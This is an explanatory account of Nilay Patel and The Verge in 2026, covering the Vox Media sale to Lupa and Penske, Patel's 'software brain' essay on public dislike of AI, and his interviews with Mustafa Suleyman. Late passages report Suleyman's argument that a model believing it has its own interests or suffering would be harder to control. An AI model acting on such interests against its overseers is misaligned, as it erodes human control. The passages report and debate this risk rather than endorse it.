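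In the same episode, The Verge announced a new home page, because the 2022 one had tried to serve two kinds of reader. Some people kept it open all day and used it in place of social media. Others came once or twice a week and could not find the best stories, so an editor had to pin important ones in place. Colleagues lobbied him constantly, and Patel joked that he had the most political job at The Verge. The new page has a plain feed on the right, with the newest items first, and groups of chosen stories on the left.

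Patel also wanted to connect the feed to open social networks such as Bluesky, where no single owner can cut off a publisher's traffic. He admitted that much of the necessary software did not exist yet. He disclosed on the show that Vox Media was suing Google over its advertising technology, so his employer stood to gain from a case against the company he had been criticising. The figures from Pew and Chartbeat, however, do not depend on his account.

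### The sale

A month later, on 20 May 2026, Vox Media announced the sale of about half the company to Lupa Systems, owned by James Murdoch, a son of the media owner Rupert Murdoch. Lupa bought New York magazine, Vox.com and the Vox Media Podcast Network, reportedly for more than $300 million. Fortune (2026) listed The Verge among the brands left out of the deal, along with Eater, SB Nation, Popsugar and The Dodo.

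Patel may have tried to find an owner for the site himself. Roush (2026), in *The Verge's Patel is seeking a buyer*, relayed a report by Oliver Darcy of the newsletter Status that Patel had been meeting investors that week, looking for a good steward for The Verge. Darcy did not know whom he had met, and Vox Media did not comment. Bankoff had told staff there were no plans to separate the remaining brands. One company was already in talks to buy all of them and reportedly would not take just some.

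The buyer was Penske Media, the publisher of Variety, Rolling Stone and The Hollywood Reporter. It announced the purchase on 18 June without giving a price. Penske had already invested $100 million in Vox Media in 2023 for a stake of about 20%, according to AdExchanger's *What Remains Of Vox Media Is Getting Bought By Penske Media Corp*.

Penske Media combined The Verge with its own existing publications in a new subsidiary called PMX, and Vox Media's old shareholders kept a minority stake. Ryan Pauley, the former president of Vox Media, runs PMX. *PMC Acquires Vox Media Brands, Creating Digital Publishing Giant* reported that the brands would continue to operate autonomously. The Verge is now a sister publication of Variety, which Patel once cited as an example of how he did not want to cover Silicon Valley.

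Penske's purchase has probably closed, but the date is uncertain. Penske announced that it had "agreed to acquire" the brands, which usually means that the parties have signed but not closed. Knapp (2026), in *Penske Acquires Remaining Vox Media Brands One Month After Murdoch*, wrote the same day that Penske had acquired them, and Barrett Media called the sale completed, but Penske's wording is the better guide to the deal's status in June. Manfredi (2026), in *James Murdoch's $300 Million Vox and New York Magazine Deal*, reported on 7 July that the Federal Trade Commission had cleared Murdoch's purchase, and Lupa Systems then announced that it had closed. Penske does not seem to have published a similar notice.

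Lupa also took the Vox Media name, and Bankoff went with it as chief executive. At the end of November 2026, Decoder's credits still described it as a production of The Verge and part of the Vox Media Podcast Network, so a Penske company makes the show and a Murdoch company distributes it. Patel had said that he never intended to rely on someone else's distribution again, but he now does so for his own podcast. The two owners have presumably signed a distribution agreement, but its terms and length are not public.

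He does not appear to have said anything in public about Penske as an owner.

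## Patel's arguments about AI, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Patel argued with Sundar Pichai about Google Zero and what AI search does to websites. By 2026, he was asking why so many people dislike AI while using it more and more. In *The People Do Not Yearn for Automation*, published on 23 April, he blamed a way of thinking he called software brain. The Verge published the essay as an article and as a fifteen-minute Decoder episode without a guest.

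### Software brain

Someone with "software brain" sees the whole world as a set of databases that people can control with the structured language of code. Patel saw some sense in this view, since Zillow is a database of houses, Uber is a database of cars and riders, and The Verge's own website is a database of stories. He traced the outlook to Marc Andreessen, the investor who wrote in 2011 that software was eating the world.

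Patel argued that people are wrong to assume that controlling a database means controlling whatever it describes. His example was DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project in the federal government, which began by taking over databases and then found that they did not match reality. He said that anyone who has run a database has seen this happen, and that the usual remedy is to change the database. He thought the AI industry instead wanted people to rearrange their lives so that software could read them, because its products work better with more data.

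Patel accepted that AI had real value in business. A company controls its own data, can demand that its databases work together, and does much of its work in a loop of collecting data, analysing it and acting on it. In private life, though, someone may have email in Gmail, messages in iMessage, a work calendar in Outlook and workouts in Peloton, and Patel said that asking people to connect all these services "freaks them out". He quoted Ezra Klein, a former colleague from Vox.com, who had visited Silicon Valley and found people opening their files, calendars and messages to AI to make themselves legible to it.

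His best-known example was his own house. Patel has automated its lights, shades and climate controls in dozens of ways, and calls himself a "smart home sicko". Apple, Google and Amazon have tried for more than a decade to interest everyone else in home automation, and in his view they have failed. He concluded that most people do not see the chance to write code as an opportunity.

### Law and code

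Patel thought lawyers were prone to a similar mistake. Lawyers and programmers both use formal language to make things happen, and both build on earlier work, whether precedent or code libraries. He credited the comparison to others, especially the law professor Lawrence Lessig. He had also made it himself in 2007, when he told Engadget's readers that "fair use" worked like a pointer in a program.

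In 2026 Patel was more interested in where the comparison fails. He described the notices people post on Facebook to forbid Mark Zuckerberg from copying their photos, as if the right words in the right order would bind the company. But nobody can apply the statute to the facts of a case and predict how a court will rule with any real certainty, because a lawyer can always argue the other side. Patel said the legal system needs that ambiguity.

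He applied this to Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, who had come on Decoder to promote an automated AI arbitration system. She had told him that people think the courts are unfair, and that they would consider a machine's decision fairer, even with a worse outcome, if they felt heard. Patel did not know whether this was correct or workable, but he called it "pure software brain". This is a weak rebuttal, because McCormack's argument, as he reported it, was about how people feel when they lose a case, and it could be right even if the law is as unpredictable as he says.

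### The polls and the marketing problem

The executives Patel interviewed all knew that AI was unpopular. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had said the industry needed to earn "social permission" for the energy it used. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted better marketing, and his company had just spent what Patel put at $200 million on a podcast.

Patel answered that AI does not have a marketing problem, because people already know what it is like. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, and almost everyone had seen AI summaries in Google search and AI-generated junk in their feeds. "You can't advertise people out of reacting to their own experiences," he said. *The world is not a database*, a blog post supporting the essay, added that AI companies are worth billions and employ some of Silicon Valley's brightest people, so they are not underdogs struggling to get a message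 out.

Patel relied on several polls. He said an NBC News poll had found that Americans viewed AI less favourably than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, and only a little more favourably than the war in Iran or the Democrats. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents had used ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot in the previous month. He also cited Quinnipiac University's findings that over half of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, more than 80% were very or somewhat concerned about it, and 35% were excited about it. According to the Gallup figures he cited, the share of Gen Z who felt hopeful about AI had fallen in a year from 27% to 18%, and the share who felt angry had risen from 22% to 31%.

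These numbers are bad for the industry, but Patel's word, "hate", is a little too strong. The Quinnipiac figures for concern and excitement add up to more than 100%, so at least 15% of people felt both. In Gallup's poll, at most 49% of young people were hopeful or angry, so a majority were neither. The change over a single year is more striking.

The figures also do not explain why people feel as they do. Patel blamed software brain, because it "flattens" people, but he also mentioned several other possible reasons, including energy use, the price of computer memory and the fear of losing a job. Someone who expects AI to take their job would presumably dislike it even if it required nothing of them. His theory is more convincing about why executives misread the public than about why the public is unhappy.

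Patel also overstated the warnings about jobs. He told listeners that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought AI would wipe out all the jobs, and that this was "not even remotely an exaggeration". In the clip he then played, Amodei was talking about entry-level white-collar work, and said there might be a serious employment crisis and that the future was hard to predict.

Opposition to AI had already turned violent. Someone had thrown Molotov cocktails at Altman's house, and others had shot at the homes of politicians who supported data centres. Patel called the violence unacceptable and told people to use their money, attention and, above all, votes. He also said that executives and politicians had helped create the sense of helplessness behind it.

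*Who Said No?* (Digitally Literate, 2026) reported that by the morning after November's midterm elections, 33 of 45 local ballot measures on data centres had passed in ways that limited construction. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they did not want a data centre in their community. Casey Newton, whom Patel once made The Verge's Silicon Valley editor, noted in *The AI backlash needs a plan* (2026) that Gina Hinojosa had won the governorship of Texas after campaigning for an immediate halt to new data centres.

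The results support Patel's claim that the anger was real and would reach politics. They are weaker evidence for software brain, because a person can object to a nearby data centre and still like ChatGPT. Newton also listed high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption among the voters' main complaints.

### Replies to the essay

Other technology writers mostly admired the essay. Willison (2026), a programmer who uses AI heavily, called it superb and expected to think about it for a long time. In *The People Do Not Yearn For Automation*, Nielsen (2026) repeated the essay's line "Computers should adapt to people" with a clapping emoji between the words.

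Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, added that he remembered people being optimistic and curious about the web in the 1990s and smartphones in the 2000s. He offered no polls from those years, but if he is right, executives cannot dismiss the reaction to AI as the usual response to important new technology.

The most direct criticism came from Unzyme Laboratories, on a company web page. The company accepted Patel's account of why the public had soured on AI and agreed that people do not yearn for automation. But it argued that people did not yearn for eyeglasses either during the thousands of years they lived without them. In its view, Patel had correctly described a current limit on what people want but mistaken it for a permanent one.

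This is a fair objection to the essay's title. People often value tools they never asked for, and what they say they want beforehand is a poor guide. But eyeglasses fit Patel's rule rather well, since an optician makes the lenses to suit the eyes. Patel had conceded that AI might become useful to people over time, and that plenty of them enjoy planning a wedding in a spreadsheet. He was objecting to products that require people to reorganise their lives first.

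The smart home is a weaker example than Patel made it seem. Home automation never attracted most people, while ChatGPT attracted hundreds of millions within a few years. One likely reason is that a new user only has to type an ordinary sentence to get an answer. In that respect the computer has adapted to the person. Patel's argument therefore fits AI agents that need access to someone's email and calendar much better than it fits chatbots.

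Patel could be right that people dislike AI even though many use it. Some use it because their employer expects it, and Google shows AI summaries to people who never chose them. Others may find a chatbot useful and still think the world would be better without the industry behind it.

Patel has not replied to the eyeglasses argument, but he addressed a similar one in June. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, told him in Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job* that people were getting immense value from chatbots, such as a parent helping a child with homework or a small business owner working out a cash flow forecast. Patel said he was not claiming there was no value, only that "the value exchange is not clear enough" to make up for the data centres and the use of everyone's work as training data. Suleyman replied, "Fair enough."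 Patel's claim here is more modest than the one in his essay, and easier to defend.

### What a computer can check

In September Patel gave another reason for writing the essay. Roush (2026), in *Why The Verge's Patel is ranting on his podcast*, quoted him telling listeners that he would have written such pieces as columns ten years earlier, but that a writer now has to "stare at the camera" to have any effect. He said he had made time for this one because the excitement about AI came from how good it was at writing software. In his view, the people spreading that excitement were ignoring "the lack of verifiability in every domain except software", though he added that this was "getting a little blurry now".

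Patel only hints at this in the essay, in the passage on the unpredictability of courts, but he explained it better to Suleyman in June. A programmer can run code and see whether it works, so an AI company can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the successful ones. A judge does not check legal writing that way, and Patel pointed out that a lawyer who gets it wrong can go to jail, which he called perhaps the worst "output validation error" there is.

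Suleyman was not sure that code was special, because a program can run perfectly and still be badly organised or not be the app the customer wanted, and someone has to judge that. He said that conversation cannot be checked automatically either, yet models had reached human level at it. When Patel asked how he measured that, Suleyman said that his assistant's daily briefing was better than his chief of staff's and that millions of people used chatbots for emotional support.

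Patel objected that these are different skills, and that he knew people who were very good at lists and very bad at emotional support. He was right that popularity is not a measure of quality. But Suleyman's first point somewhat weakens the original argument, because if models learned to write well-organised code without an automatic test for good organisation, they may be able to learn other things that are hard to check.

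Mathematics was already an exception when Patel wrote the essay. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in a formal language that lets a computer check every step.

So "every domain except software" was too broad from the start. But progress in mathematics is weak evidence about the law, Patel's favourite example. Nobody can check in advance whether a judge will accept the argument in a brief, though a computer can check that the cases it cites exist.

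### The Suleyman interviews

Suleyman has been on Decoder three times. He ran Microsoft's consumer AI products at the time of the first interview, *Mustafa Suleyman says conversational AI is the next web browser*, in 2024, when Patel asked him about the company's relationship with OpenAI. By the second, in June 2026, he was building Microsoft's own frontier models, which compete with the most capable ones. The third, in September, was about whether the whole industry should slow down.

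Patel was at his most persistent in June, when he read Suleyman a prediction that Suleyman had given the Financial Times four months earlier. It said that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people within 12 to 18 months. Patel took this to mean that those people would have no jobs in a year. Suleyman replied that he had said "tasks", and that a job consists of many tasks and can survive losing some.

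Suleyman was right about the wording. It was an odd slip for Patel, who used to complain that reporters misread contracts. Patel recovered by asking whether the practice of law would still look totally different within a year, which is a reasonable reading of "most tasks". Suleyman did not repeat his timeline, but said people could argue over whether it would take a few years, a decade or twenty years.

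Patel also asked Suleyman about training data, much as he had asked Pichai about Sora. They had been discussing distillation, in which a company trains its model on a rival model's answers, and Suleyman said he understood why that frustrated Anthropic. Patel asked whether he also understood the frustration of writers and YouTubers whose work AI companies had scraped. Suleyman said he did. When Patel asked if Microsoft had paid for all its data, Suleyman said that much of it came from the open web "in the normal way".

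Near the end, Patel brought up Anthropic's refusal to say whether its model, Claude, is conscious. Suleyman criticised the constitution, a document Anthropic uses to train Claude, which includes speculation about the model's welfare. He called this "really, really dangerous", a remark reported in eWeek's *Microsoft AI Chief Calls Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* (2026). He thought Claude had absorbed the speculation in training and then repeated it convincingly enough to fool the people who wrote it. He wanted AI to be a controllable tool, without ideas about its own suffering. He also said Anthropic's leaders were good people and open to feedback.

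Suleyman argued that models cannot suffer, because suffering is biological, but he offered little evidence beyond how companies train them. He also argued that a model that believes it has interests will be harder to control, which could be true whether or not the model is conscious. Patel said, "I think I agree with you," but suggested that happiness was a better test of consciousness than suffering, saying that his two young children easily made each other suffer.

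By September, Suleyman's criticism had become a campaign. CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings* reported on an essay in which he said trying to develop conscious AI would be "catastrophic" for humanity. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, reported his warning that Anthropic's training methods could make AI impossible to control. He shared some of Anthropic's fears, so he was not simply attacking a competitor. Duprey (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Agrees*, wrote that Suleyman had cited a security breach as proof that the industry had lost control of its technology, and that he wanted rival companies to coordinate.

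Anthropic had just called for AI development to slow down. According to Holmes in *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?*, the leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft made similar calls, while Mark Zuckerberg subtly disagreed. In *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real*, on 17 September, Patel set out to ask Suleyman which dangers were real and whether the industry needed to slow down "before it kills us all". He also wanted to know whether alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, was up to the task.

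The full title of the episode added that Anthropic was making the threats worse. That was Suleyman's view, and Patel's agreement in June does not commit him to it, because it was about consciousness, not control. The show notes linked to a Verge article on whether the proposed slowdown was a safety pact or a cartel. The question is sensible because competition regulators would normally take an interest in an agreement among competitors to release less, whatever the reason for it.

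### Catastrophic risk and privacy

Patel does not appear to have said how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is. In the April essay he mentioned that new models might cause a disastrous security failure, but only as one more reason AI sounded like a bad deal. In June he told Suleyman that he had "a lot of open questions" about whether large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, could lead to AI as capable as people, because he thought they did not know anything. Suleyman disagreed and called the models a compressed store of knowledge. Patel's doubt suggests he was then less worried about superintelligence than many of his guests, though he may have changed his mind by September.

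He has been more definite about privacy. On 10 July 2026 Willison posted a remark by Patel from The Vergecast under the heading of augmented reality, which usually means glasses that add information to what the wearer sees. Patel said that building what everybody considered the next big thing would require invading people's privacy. "And maybe you shouldn't," he added. He thought there was a very strong argument that the harm to society was too great and that "we should stop it". He did not say whether he meant by law or by the companies' own decision. In April he had predicted that most people would turn down products that needed to watch them all the time, but a ban would also apply to people who wanted those products.
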